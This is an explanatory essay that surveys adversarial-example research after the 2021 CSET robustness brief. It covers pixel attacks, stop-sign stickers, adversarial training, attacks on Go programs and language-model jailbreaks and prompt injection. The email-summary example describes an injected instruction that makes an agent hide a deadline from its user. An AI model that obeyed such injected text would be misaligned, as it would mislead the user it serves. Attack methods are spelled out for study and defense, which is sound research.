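# "Key Concepts in AI Safety: Robustness and Adversarial Examples", the 2021 CSET brief for policymakers

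## What the brief says and whom it was written for

*Key Concepts in AI Safety: Robustness and Adversarial Examples* is a short introduction for policymakers to a weakness of machine learning systems. A system that performs well in testing can fail on an input that differs from the data it learned from, and an opponent can build such inputs on purpose. The brief's readers may have to decide whether an agency should buy a system or a regulator should allow one, and few of them will have trained a model. Tim G. J. Rudner and Helen Toner wrote the brief in 2021 for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research organization at Georgetown University's Walsh School of Foreign Service. Rudner was then a doctoral student in computer science at Oxford and a non-resident fellow at CSET, and Toner was the center's director of strategy. CSET, founded in January 2019, studies how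 new technologies affect security and offers nonpartisan analysis to policymakers.

The brief is the second in a series of five. In the CSET overview that opens the series, Rudner and Toner explain that control theory lets engineers build aircraft and cars with an extremely low, validated chance of failure. Machine learning offered no comparable guarantee, they wrote, so anyone who deployed such a system risked having it fail in an unforeseen situation. They define "AI safety" as technical research that looks for the causes of unintended behavior and tries to make it rarer. They sort its problems into three groups: robustness (whether a system stays within safe limits in unfamiliar settings), assurance (whether its human operators can analyze and understand it), and specification (whether its behavior matches its designer's intentions).

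The later briefs cover the rest of that scheme. The third, *Key Concepts in AI Safety: Interpretability in Machine Learning* (Rudner and Toner, 2021), argues that no one can yet explain reliably why a large neural network decides as it does, and advises using simpler models where possible. The fourth, *Specification in Machine Learning* (Rudner and Toner, 2021), deals with designers who can write down only an approximation of what they want. For example, when designers used points as the goal in a boat-racing game, the boat circled a harbor collecting points and never finished the race. CSET added a fifth brief in June 2024, on how to build models that accurately estimate how likely they are to be wrong.

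### How a model learns, and where it stops working

Rudner and Toner begin with the spread of machine learning into areas where failures do serious harm. They write that systems used there will have to be much more reliable than they were in 2021 and operate safely under a wide range of conditions. They spend the rest of the introduction explaining why that is hard.

A machine learning model is a statistical description of how inputs, such as photographs, relate to outputs, such as the label "dog". It contains adjustable numbers called parameters, from a handful in the simplest models to hundreds of billions in the largest. Training adjusts these parameters, and Rudner and Toner describe the usual procedure in their brief on specification. The designer chooses an objective function, a formula whose value rises as the model performs worse, and a learning algorithm then changes the parameters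 little by little to lower that value. For an image classifier, the formula might in effect count the training images the model labels wrongly. A trained model can make predictions, steer a vehicle, or generate pictures and text.

That count depends only on images in the training set. The designer wants a model that classifies every image correctly, but trains it to make few mistakes on a particular collection and hopes it will then do well on other images. Rudner and Toner illustrate this with ImageNet, a dataset of millions of labeled pictures used to train many image classifiers. Such a classifier is useful only if it also works on real-life pictures that are not in ImageNet.

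According to the brief, the deep neural networks behind most modern systems handle new inputs better than many other approaches. The introduction gives the example of a network that has learned to tell cats from dogs in black-and-white photographs, which will probably succeed on similar photographs in color. But even the most sophisticated systems fail on inputs "meaningfully different" from their training data. If the cat-and-dog classifier was never trained on fish, it cannot recognize one.

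The fish example combines two faults. A classifier whose only labels are "cat" and "dog" cannot answer "fish", however well it reads images, until someone adds that label and retrains it. It may also misclassify a dog photographed through thick fog, even though "dog" is one of its labels, because its training images contained little fog. Researchers call the underlying cause distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. Robustness here means a system's ability to keep working within safe limits on unfamiliar or hostile inputs. It does not require a correct answer every time. A car that slows down when it cannot interpret its camera image is behaving robustly.

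One way to get that kind of caution is to have the model estimate how likely it is to be right. CSET's *Key Takeaways* for the fifth brief set the standard that a model should be right 80 percent of the time when it reports 80 percent confidence, and that its estimates should remain reliable under distribution shift. Existing methods don't meet this standard. Some work only for selected kinds of unfamiliar data, and others have mathematical guarantees that depend on assumptions unlikely to hold outside the laboratory.

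Rudner and Toner end their introduction by observing that people cannot always intuit which inputs will be "meaningfully" different to the model. Much of the introduction's argument depends on that word, because the visible size of a change is a poor guide to whether the model will fail. Going from black and white to color alters almost every pixel, and any viewer notices at once, yet the network still works. Testers therefore cannot always list the dangerous conditions in advance so that operators can switch the system off when one arises. Good results on images that look varied to a human tester are also weaker evidence of safety than they appear.

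### Inputs that someone builds to make a model fail

The extreme case is an input that looks normal to a person and still defeats the model. In its summary of the brief, CSET calls adversarial examples "a major challenge to robustness". The introduction describes them as a particularly difficult type of input and promises a safety approach to prevent the failures they cause. A year later, in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and a CSET colleague defined adversarial examples as inputs "intentionally designed to cause machine learning systems to fail" (Toner and Acharya, 2022). The classic ones are photographs with altered pixels, but the definition also covers road signs with stickers on them, doctored sound recordings and doctored text. The change that turns an ordinary input into an adversarial example is called a perturbation, and it is often, but not always,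 too small to see.

CSET had already published a demonstration of an adversarial example in *Hacking AI* (2020). Andrew Lohn gave a common image classifier a photograph of Healy Hall, on the Georgetown campus. The classifier had no label for schools or universities. Its top label was "castle", with 85.8 percent confidence, followed by "palace" and "monastery", which was a sensible result for a stone building with towers. Lohn then ran a published attack that makes many small changes to the pixels while limiting how much any one of them can change. The new picture looked the same to the eye, but the classifier labeled it a triceratops with 99.9 percent confidence.

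Lohn made many versions of the attack in one afternoon, none longer than 20 lines of code, and each ran in about a second on free computing time. He had an exact copy of the model he was attacking, which was a large advantage. He writes that the doctored picture would still have a good chance of fooling classifiers he had no copy of, but that getting them to label it "triceratops" in particular would be harder.

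The Healy Hall example also shows why operators cannot rely on low confidence alone to detect errors. The classifier was more confident in labeling the altered photograph a dinosaur than in labeling the original a castle. A system set to alert its operator whenever confidence fell below 90 percent would have flagged the original photograph but not the altered one.

### Accident and attack

Fog on a road and a doctored photograph can cause the same wrong label. The introduction moves from one kind of case to the other with little discussion of the difference, which is large for anyone who has to manage the risk. Suppose a sign-reading system misreads one image in a million. If those images turn up by chance, the failures will be rare and scattered, engineers can estimate their rate from tests, and more varied training data will probably reduce it. But an opponent who finds one such image can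 present it every time. The danger then depends on the worst input the opponent can find and deliver, so the average error rate is a poor measure of it. Once engineers fix that failure, the opponent can look for another.

Chance failures can happen in ordinary conditions. Lohn reports that Twitter's system for spotting misleading posts about COVID-19 flagged one that urged people not to "give oxygen" to the idea that strong AI was close, though nobody had tried to fool the system. It had presumably linked the word "oxygen" with the disease.

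Communications engineers have long distinguished accidental errors from deliberate tampering, and *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) borrows their example. Alice sends Bob a message. If noise on the line may garble it, she adds an error-correcting code, which lets Bob detect and repair the damage. If an eavesdropper, Eve, may alter it on purpose, the code doesn't help, because Eve can compute a valid code for her altered message. Alice instead needs a cryptographic tag, calculated from the message and a secret key, which Bob can check and Eve cannot forge. The paper divides the whole field the same way, using "safety" for failures that no one intended and "security" for deliberate attacks. Usage is far from settled, and in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024), Qi, Huang and colleagues considered the confusion serious enough to propose a common frame of reference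 for the two communities.

Under the 2025 definition, adversarial examples belong to security, so Rudner and Toner were wrong to classify them under robustness. Their own definition avoids this problem because it requires only that a system stay within safe limits in unfamiliar settings, regardless of who made them unfamiliar. Toner and Acharya also describe robustness research broadly, and explicitly divide it into work on deliberate attacks and work on incidental failures, such as using a model in a setting it was not trained for. The research leans toward attacks. Of the three groups of robustness papers they found by tracing citations, the largest had 4,406 papers, almost all on adversarial examples, and the others had 967 and 781. Their method probably exaggerates this imbalance because they left "distributional shift" out of their search terms as too common elsewhere in machine learning.

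Engineers who must argue that a particular system is safe sometimes treat attacks and natural disturbances separately. In a worked example in *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024), a risk analysis for an autonomous system rated the chance that anyone would craft adversarial examples against it as negligible. The safety case therefore required evidence only about natural disturbances such as sensor noise, dust on the lens and bad weather. This is reasonable if no one has a motive to attack the system, but testing on the system's own data can't confirm that, and it may stop being true while the system is in service.

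### Two earlier primers that began from the attacker

When the brief came out in 2021, policymakers could already read about adversarial examples in at least two longer reports, both of which treat them as a security problem. In the Belfer Center's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Marcus Comiter presents them as a new kind of cyberattack that can use physical objects as weapons. For example, a few pieces of tape on a stop sign could make a self-driving car mistake it for a green light. He lists the five areas most immediately exposed to attack: content filters, the military, law enforcement, civil society, and human tasks that AI is taking over. Readers of such a list are led to ask who would attack these targets and why.

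Lohn also borrows his categories from computer security. Attacks on integrity cause a model to make mistakes, attacks on confidentiality make it leak information, and attacks on availability slow it down or stop it. Adversarial examples are one way to attack integrity. Another is data poisoning, in which the attacker plants misleading patterns in the training data. Lohn warns that too much attention to adversarial examples could lead people to neglect other serious attacks. That warning is relevant to this brief, which names adversarial examples in its title.

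Lohn was pessimistic about defenses. Attackers kept defeating new ones, retraining a model took more resources than finding a new attack, and he compared the flaws to faults in computer hardware, which are hard to repair after the fact. He therefore expected robustness to come mainly from system-level defenses, which protect a model through the parts around it, such as extra sensors, human checks or limited permissions. His example is again a stop sign, this time with a sticker that makes a car's vision model read it as a 45 mph limit. This causes harm only if the car then drives into a busy intersection. If the car's system also takes into account that intersections usually have stop signs, detects crossing traffic by laser and registers other cars stopping, the car can still brake. The risk can then stay low even though the vision model is as easy to fool as before. Lohn adds that an attacker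 may compromise several components at once, or find one that all the others depend on.

The safety framing has a clear advantage over these reports for readers with no attacker in mind. A hospital that buys software to read scans may reasonably doubt that anyone will tamper with them, but it still has to know whether the software will work on images from a new scanner. Adversarial examples bear on that question even without an attacker, because they are evidence about what the model has learned. A classifier that labels Healy Hall a triceratops after changes no one can see is not recognizing buildings the way people do, and its good scores on ordinary photographs did not reveal this. The framing also places robustness failures alongside the other ways a system can go wrong. A model can withstand every attack and still optimize a badly chosen objective, which a reader of Comiter or Lohn might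 not think to check.

A general definition of robustness leaves out the attacker. Security analysts work from a threat model, a statement of what an attacker knows, can change and wants. Lohn uses that kind of reasoning to distinguish risks. Few people have much reason to sabotage film recommendations, while military systems face rich and determined adversaries, so the same technical flaw may be tolerable in one and disqualifying in the other. A buyer can't make that distinction using a general definition of robustness. The definition also omits attacks on confidentiality, in which the model answers every question correctly and the attacker learns from the answers whose medical records it was trained on.

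The series also focuses on the model more than the system around it. In the overview, Rudner and Toner say that they will cover technical solutions and set aside how to fit AI systems into existing networks and how to train the people who operate them, though they grant that both deserve substantial attention. Yet much of what Lohn hoped for depends on these two topics, including operators who override odd decisions and designers who make sure that no single component can cause a crash. Rudner and Toner do mention a system-level defense in the specification brief, where they note that developers often pair a model with explicit rules that block undesired behavior.

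CSET itself has used more than one framing. Two years after the brief, its workshop report *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) returned to the language of security and added a discussion of legal implications. Lohn co-wrote it with lawyers and people from outside the center.

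## Laboratory experiments on image classifiers

The method Lohn used on the photograph of Healy Hall goes back to an experiment in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). The researchers took photographs that a network labeled correctly and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce a label they had chosen. For AlexNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet, they chose "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

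The direction of a distortion evidently matters much more than its size. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, an adversarial distortion of about 0.06 reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise some sixteen times as strong left the digits hardly readable, yet accuracy was still 51 percent.

Szegedy and colleagues also tested the altered digits on networks they had not attacked. Digits altered to fool one small network fooled a second, slightly smaller one 20.3 percent of the time, while stronger random noise never fooled it. Some altered digits also fooled networks trained on entirely different examples. An attacker can therefore use their own model to create images that fool someone else's, although the success rate drops sharply.

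### How small changes add up

Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples sit in rare "pockets" scattered among the normal images. A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered a simpler explanation, which starts from a linear classifier. Such a classifier multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the results, and picks a label based on whether the total is above or below zero.

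Suppose an attacker may change each input by at most a small amount ε. The attacker raises every input that has a positive weight by ε and lowers every input that has a negative weight by ε. All the changes then push the score the same way. With n inputs and an average absolute weight of m, the total shift is

shift = ε × n × m

The shift in the score grows with the number of inputs, even though the limit on each input stays fixed. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three color values per pixel, has 150,528 inputs. Suppose the average absolute weight is 0.01 and ε is 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. The score then moves by 150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255, or about 5.9. If the classifier converts its score to a probability with the standard logistic function, that shift can take it from 95 percent confidence in one label to 95 percent confidence in the other. Random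 changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If all the weights have the same absolute value, random changes typically move the score by only about 0.015.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are nearly linear, because designers build them from nearly linear parts that are easy to train. To test this, they devised the fast gradient sign method, which calculates whether raising or lowering each input value would increase the model's error, then moves every value by ε in that direction. They tried it on GoogLeNet, another ImageNet classifier, using a photograph of a panda and an ε of 0.007, equivalent to the smallest change the image file can record. The panda looked the same, but GoogLeNet's label changed.

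The method also worked on whole datasets. On MNIST, with a larger ε of 0.25 that left the digits legible, one network misclassified 89.4 percent of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent. Combining twelve networks helped little, since an attack aimed at all twelve together still caused errors on 91.1 percent of the images.

Researchers accept this arithmetic but disagree about how well it explains real networks. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that the original score is also a sum over all the inputs. A shift of 5.9 changes the label only if the score started within 5.9 of the boundary, and in a larger image of the same kind the starting score should be larger too. They enlarged MNIST digits from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, which multiplied the number of inputs by about 50, and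 the perturbations needed to fool a linear classifier looked no smaller. They also built a linear classifier with no adversarial examples. It separated images whose right half was black from images whose right half was white, and changing its answer required visibly repainting that half.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) tested the linear explanation on small deep networks. Many networks are linear within small regions and change slope at the borders between them. If the linear explanation held literally, an image and its adversarial version would lie in the same region. Sotoudeh and Thakur calculated exactly where the straight line between the two crossed a border, and found many crossings, usually more than along a line in a random direction. Estimating the slopes further along the line from the slope at the original image gave an average error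 above 250 percent. Networks trained to resist attack were also more linear than ordinary ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear.

Researchers have since proposed several other causes. One is that networks rely on "non-robust features", patterns that help predict the label but that a tiny perturbation can erase or fake. Another is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons, so the features interfere with one another. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) argues for superposition but grants that no explanation is widely accepted.

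A third proposal concerns how much of the space of possible images a network assigns to each label. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied classifiers for CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs sorted into ten classes. Each photograph is made up of 3,072 numbers. Real photographs of one class vary in roughly 20 independent ways, while the images that a standard network confidently assigns to that class vary in about 3,060, and most of those images look like noise to a person. Almost any picture is therefore close to something the network would label a cat. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had smaller sets of confidently labeled images, but this correlation does not show which causes which.

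### Stickers on a stop sign

All these attacks altered image files, where the attacker controls every pixel. A road sign is harder to attack because the camera's distance and angle keep changing, the attacker can't alter the background, and a camera may not register a very faint change. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) addressed these problems by searching for one perturbation that worked across many photographs of a sign, taken from different positions and further varied by computer. They confined it to patches on the sign, used only colors a printer could reproduce, and shaped it to look like graffiti.

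Researchers put black and white stickers on a real stop sign to make a classifier label it "Speed Limit 45", the same misreading as in Lohn's later example. In the laboratory, the classifier misread the sign as intended from all 15 camera positions, which were 5 to 40 feet away. The researchers then drove toward the sign at up to 20 mph with a phone camera on the car and tested every tenth frame of the video. The classifier read the sign as the speed limit in 84.8 percent of those frames, while it read an unaltered sign correctly every time.

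The team had built the classifier for the experiment and had full access to it. It was 91 percent accurate on 17 kinds of American sign. They also cropped the sign out of each picture by hand. When they cropped more loosely, the classifier read the stickered sign as "Speed Limit 45" only about 70 percent of the time, although it was still wrong about 90 percent of the time. A driving system must first use a detector to find the sign in a whole street scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that the altered signs did not fool standard detectors. Eykholt and colleagues later reported that an improved version of their attack did. The experiment proves that physical attacks on a classifier are possible, but it does not estimate the risk to a complete car. Tests on commercial vehicles address that risk more directly.

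### Training on the worst case

The obvious defense is to train the model on adversarial examples. When Goodfellow and colleagues did this on MNIST, the error rate under their own attack fell from 89.4 to 17.9 percent. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the idea the form that most later work uses:

minimize over θ the average, over all (x, y), of [ the maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

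Here x is an image, y its correct label and θ the model's parameters. The perturbation is δ, and S is the set of perturbations the attacker may use, for example all those that change each pixel value by at most 8/255. L is the loss, the value of the objective function for one image. The maximization inside the brackets is the attack, which searches for the allowed perturbation that raises the loss on the image the most. The minimization outside is ordinary training, except that it adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the attacked images instead of the originals.

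Nobody can check every perturbation in S, so Mądry and colleagues approximated the maximum. Their attack, projected gradient descent, starts from a random point within the limit and takes several small steps toward higher loss, returning to the limit whenever a step goes past it. Networks trained against a large single-step attack learned to handle that attack but had no resistance to projected gradient descent. The repeated steps also require a lot of computation, because on CIFAR-10 each training image needed seven of them before the model could learn from it.

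Their best CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3 percent of ordinary images correctly and 45.8 percent under the strongest attack they tried, a large improvement over undefended networks, which often score close to zero on such tests. On the much easier MNIST digits, the figures were 98.8 and 89.3 percent. To check whether their attack was missing worse perturbations, they restarted it from 100,000 random points around selected images and kept arriving at similar losses. That makes a much stronger attack of the same type unlikely, but doesn't rule out one that works differently.

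### Re-testing published defenses

Many other defenses had seemed better when they were proposed. In 2017, almost no researchers who proposed a defense tested it with adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defense, but by 2020 most did. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined whether the better testing had produced better defenses. They chose thirteen defenses accepted at leading machine learning conferences, each based on a different idea, read the papers and source code for possible weak points, and wrote an attack for each defense.

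All thirteen attacks succeeded, and most reduced accuracy under attack to that of a model with no defense. The new attacks used known techniques and were simpler than those in the original papers. The defenders had usually reused an attack that beat an earlier defense without adapting it to their own. Others designed attacks to maximize a quantity that did not track success, so even a perfect search could have missed the adversarial examples.

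One of the thirteen defenses, k-Winners Take All, looked strong but was not. At each layer, the network keeps only its largest values and sets the rest to zero, so small changes to the input make its output jump unpredictably. Attacks that follow the slope of the loss therefore struggle to find adversarial examples, even though they still exist. When slopes are uninformative, Tramèr and colleagues recommend trying attacks that need only the model's outputs. They also found that several defenses combined with adversarial training were weaker than adversarial training alone.

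The thirteen defenses were not chosen at random, and the team did not claim that the ideas behind them were worthless. But the defenses had passed peer review, and nearly all the defenders had tried to attack their own work. A buyer should therefore treat a developer's robustness score as a record of which attacks have failed so far, and ask whether someone with no stake in the product has tried to break it. Running a standard set of attacks is not enough, because no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defenses.

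### What a mathematical proof covers

A certified defense proves that no perturbation within a stated limit can change the model's answer. One way is to build the network so that a perturbation can change each score by at most K times the perturbation's size. A perturbation of size ε can then lower the top label's score by at most K × ε and raise the runner-up's by at most K × ε, so it cannot reverse their order if the top label leads by more than 2 × K × ε. Another way is to calculate, layer by layer, the range of values the network could produce from all the permitted inputs. If the correct label scores highest even in the least favorable case, no permitted perturbation can change the answer.

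These proofs hold against attacks no one has invented yet, but so far they cover only small changes and come with a large loss of accuracy. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) compares several methods on CIFAR-10. When changes were limited to 2/255 per pixel value, the best method had proofs for 62.7 percent of test images and classified 79.8 percent of unaltered images correctly. When the limit was 8/255, the best method had proofs for only 35.3 percent and classified about 50 percent of unaltered images correctly.

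A proof also applies only to the kind of change it covers. The paper's own network, BRONet-L, limits the overall size of a perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. It had proofs for 42.5 percent of images at an overall size of 108/255, or about 0.42. An attacker who may change every value by 8/255 can reach an overall size of about 1.7, four times as large. Against that attacker, the network's accuracy was 21.0 percent.

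Stickers, fog and a change of camera angle fall outside such limits. For a new image with no known label, a proof guarantees only that nearby images get the same answer, and that answer may be wrong for all of them.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Mądry and colleagues trained the same type of CIFAR-10 network to 95.2 percent accuracy with normal training and 87.3 percent with adversarial training. A few months after Rudner and Toner's brief, CSET published another on this trade-off between accuracy and robustness, Hoffman's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense* (2021). It gives the example of a classifier that tells wolves from huskies partly by the snow in the picture. Snow is a useful clue, but an attacker can add it to a photograph of a husky. A model trained to ignore snow is harder to fool but has less information for telling the animals apart.

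There is some direct evidence for this mechanism. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) describes a test on artificial data in which the researchers chose in advance which features a small perturbation could destroy. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly those features. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that, on real images, giving robustness more weight in training steadily raised accuracy under attack and lowered ordinary accuracy in both CIFAR-10 networks tested.

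Whether trading accuracy for robustness is worthwhile depends on the threat. Hoffman imagines a choice between a self-driving system that crashes once every million miles and a more robust one that crashes once every 100,000. Over ten million miles, that is 10 crashes against 100, so the robust system is safer only if it prevents more than 90 crashes that attackers would otherwise cause. The choice is harder in cyber defense, where attacks are routine. Hardening an antivirus model against disguised malware may make it miss more undisguised malware. Hoffman therefore advises governments to promote a mix of systems, including some that don't use machine learning, so that one model's weakness does less damage.

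Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, measured the cost across 186 models on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers. RobustBench tests each model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. In July 2026 its newest entries dated from 2024, so the best scores on record there in 2025 and 2026 were these:

| Test | Largest change per pixel value | Most robust model, under attack | Same model, ordinary images | Best ordinary model |
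|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

Even with no attacker present, the most robust CIFAR-10 model makes about thirteen times as many mistakes as the best ordinary one, and the most robust ImageNet model makes more than twice as many. Part of that gap comes from differences in design and training data. When Bunzel compared robust models only with ordinary models of the same design, the robust ones were still less accurate, by an average of about 8 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The scores under attack are upper limits, as Salvatore and colleagues note, because a stronger attack could lower them. Scores from a fixed set of attacks call for particular caution, given what happened to the thirteen defenses.

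The trade-off may not be permanent. People recognize objects accurately and aren't fooled by the perturbations that fool networks, so at least one visual system combines accuracy with robustness. Larger networks also help. Mądry and colleagues found that very small networks trained against a strong attack assigned every image the same label, while wider ones learned to resist the attack. The evidence that more data helps is less direct. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists a 2023 model with 70.69 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, whose developers had enlarged the training set with images generated by a diffusion model. That is far above the 45.8 percent of 2017, but the networks and training methods had changed too.

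The yearly averages on RobustBench support the same conclusion. Between 2019 and 2024, the average ordinary accuracy of robust models rose from 87.0 to 91.4 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 62.6 to 77.4 percent on ImageNet. Extra data can't explain much of the ImageNet gain, because 29 of the 30 ImageNet models used none. Better designs, better training methods and more computing power are all possible causes, but the averages don't show how much each contributed.

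## Tests of whether more capable systems are harder to fool

Robust image classifiers have improved since 2019, so the weakness Rudner and Toner describe might fade on its own as AI systems become more capable. The board game Go is a clean test of this. The best Go programs have been far stronger than any human for years, so a general lack of skill can't explain their failures. The game also favors the defender, because an attacker has at most a few hundred legal moves on each turn. And since every game is a contest, ordinary training already rewards a program for being hard to beat.

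### Beating a superhuman Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself. It chooses moves by combining a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. When it searches 4,096 positions per move, it is much stronger than the best human players.

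The researchers trained an opponent for KataGo by having it play against a frozen copy of the program. They could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its parameters. Their first opponent won by getting KataGo to pass when doing so ended the game and lost it on points. It won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo without search, and its training used 0.13 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

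Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing early and trained a new opponent, which exploited a different weakness with what is now known as the cyclic attack. KataGo's stones form a large ring, the opponent gradually surrounds it, and KataGo doesn't respond until it is too late to save it. The attack also worked against the original KataGo. Even when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, the opponent won 72 percent of games.

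Both opponents lose to amateurs, and they beat KataGo only by steering the game into positions that it misjudges. Human experts have since learned the cyclic attack and used it without a computer's help to beat several superhuman programs.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses by training new opponents against each defended program. KataGo's developer had already added the first, which started a small share of the program's training games from positions containing the cyclic attack. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds of adversarial training, alternately training an opponent to beat KataGo and KataGo to beat that opponent. For the third, they built a new program around a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly, in case KataGo's focus on small neighborhoods made it vulnerable.

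| Program under attack | Positions searched per move | Win rate of an opponent trained against it |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no repair | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on cyclic positions | 512 | 91% |
| The same | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more of this training | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and repair | 512 | 81% |
| The same | 65,536 | 42% |
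| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The extra training protected KataGo against the attacks it covered. The version trained on cyclic positions never lost to the original opponent, and in the nine-round experiment each new version soon learned to beat the previous opponent in more than 95 percent of games. But new opponents kept finding other ways to win, often with little computing power. The one that won 81 percent of games used less than 5 percent of the computing power that had gone into the program it beat. Most of the new attacks were variations on the cyclic one. The exception, which won 91 percent of games, got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason.

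The repairs also made some attacks much weaker. The opponent that won 81 percent of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move won only 4 percent when it searched 4,096. The 42 percent in the table is for a different opponent, which needed far more training. An attacker therefore had to do more training to beat a KataGo that had both the extra training and time to search.

People find the variants easy to handle once someone has explained the cyclic attack. KataGo's developer, commenting on the blog post *Beyond the Board*, noted that there are enormously many possible cyclic situations and that each opponent settles on the first variant it finds. KataGo apparently learns to handle particular rings without learning the general rule.

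A later design did better, though on an easier test. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined the two types of network in one program and trained it on a million human games. They found that this design cut the attack's success rate from 70.44 to 23.91 percent in a test using 24 games released by Wang and colleagues. However, those games came from the original opponent, and KataGo's repaired versions also did well until someone trained a new opponent.

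### What counts as fooling a language model

Go has a fixed list of moves and images have a natural measure of a small change, but the text given to a language model has neither. Deleting the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a request, while adding a page of irrelevant text may leave it unchanged. This is a problem for adversarial training, which needs a set of permitted perturbations to train on. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, point out that developers cannot list in advance every change an attacker might make to a text. Developers therefore train on the attacks they already know, while attackers look for others.

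A language model can also fail by following instructions it shouldn't. A user can word a request so that the model breaks its developer's rules, which is called a jailbreak. Attackers who never interact with the model can use prompt injection, hiding instructions in material it reads, such as an email or a web page, to divert it from its user's task. The model receives both the user's request and the outside material as text, and has to distinguish the instructions it should follow from the rest.

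*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. One message, disguised as marketing, contains an instruction to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack works, the user gets a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline.

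A program can often check whether a prompt injection has worked, for example by testing whether an email was marked as read. Jailbreaks are harder to score. Zaremba and colleagues found that even human graders often disagreed about whether an answer broke the rules, for example when it discussed plagiarism in general terms but might not have given enough detail to help anyone commit it.

### Model size and longer reasoning

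Larger models are not reliably harder to fool. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) adapted language models of many sizes to classification tasks, such as recognizing spam or telling positive film reviews from negative ones. They then attacked the models by adding a short string of text to each input. On film reviews, the attack almost always fooled the smallest model in one family but fooled the largest, which had about 1,500 times as many parameters, less than 20 percent of the time. On spam, however, one model was easier to fool than another less than one-fiftieth its size.

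Adversarial training helped much more consistently. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack's success from over 90 percent to under 20 percent, and further rounds brought it below 5 percent. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computing power overall. They also kept more protection when the attacker placed the string slightly earlier in the text. When the attacker moved it to the beginning, training against the old position did not reliably protect models of any size.

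Howe and colleagues also compared the costs to each side. They calculated how much computing power an attacker needs to keep succeeding 2 percent of the time as the defender trains for longer. Their trend lines have roughly this form:

attack compute = c × (defense compute)^s

For every model size studied, s was below 1. If s were 0.5, for instance, and a defender quadrupled the computing power used for training, the attacker would only need to double theirs. The attacker's position therefore improves when both sides use more computing power. But c rose with model size, so attacking a sufficiently large model could take more computing power than defending it. That is a long extrapolation, since the largest model tested had under 12 billion parameters.

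Longer reasoning offers another kind of protection. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI let two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, use more computing power to reason before answering. In one test, the model had to answer a question using a web page where the researchers had inserted instructions to reply "COMPROMISED". In another, they added text meant to make the model answer 42 to an arithmetic problem. The attacks generally worked less often as the models reasoned for longer, and in many cases their success rate approached zero.

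The researchers had not trained the models against these attacks. Longer reasoning also tends to improve ordinary answers, so it avoids the loss of accuracy that adversarial training causes in image classifiers, although each answer takes more computation. Longer reasoning helped less when the rule was unclear. Attackers could look for a wording that made it debatable whether an answer would break the rule, and reasoning for longer did not remove the ambiguity.

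Two later papers narrow the result further. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that longer reasoning also protects smaller open models, but only while the reasoning is hidden from attackers. When attackers could see it, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning helps most when a model is already robust, for example from adversarial training. KataGo followed a similar pattern. Search alone did not protect the 2022 version, but against some opponents it greatly helped the version that had nine rounds of extra training.

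### Filters and wrongly refused requests

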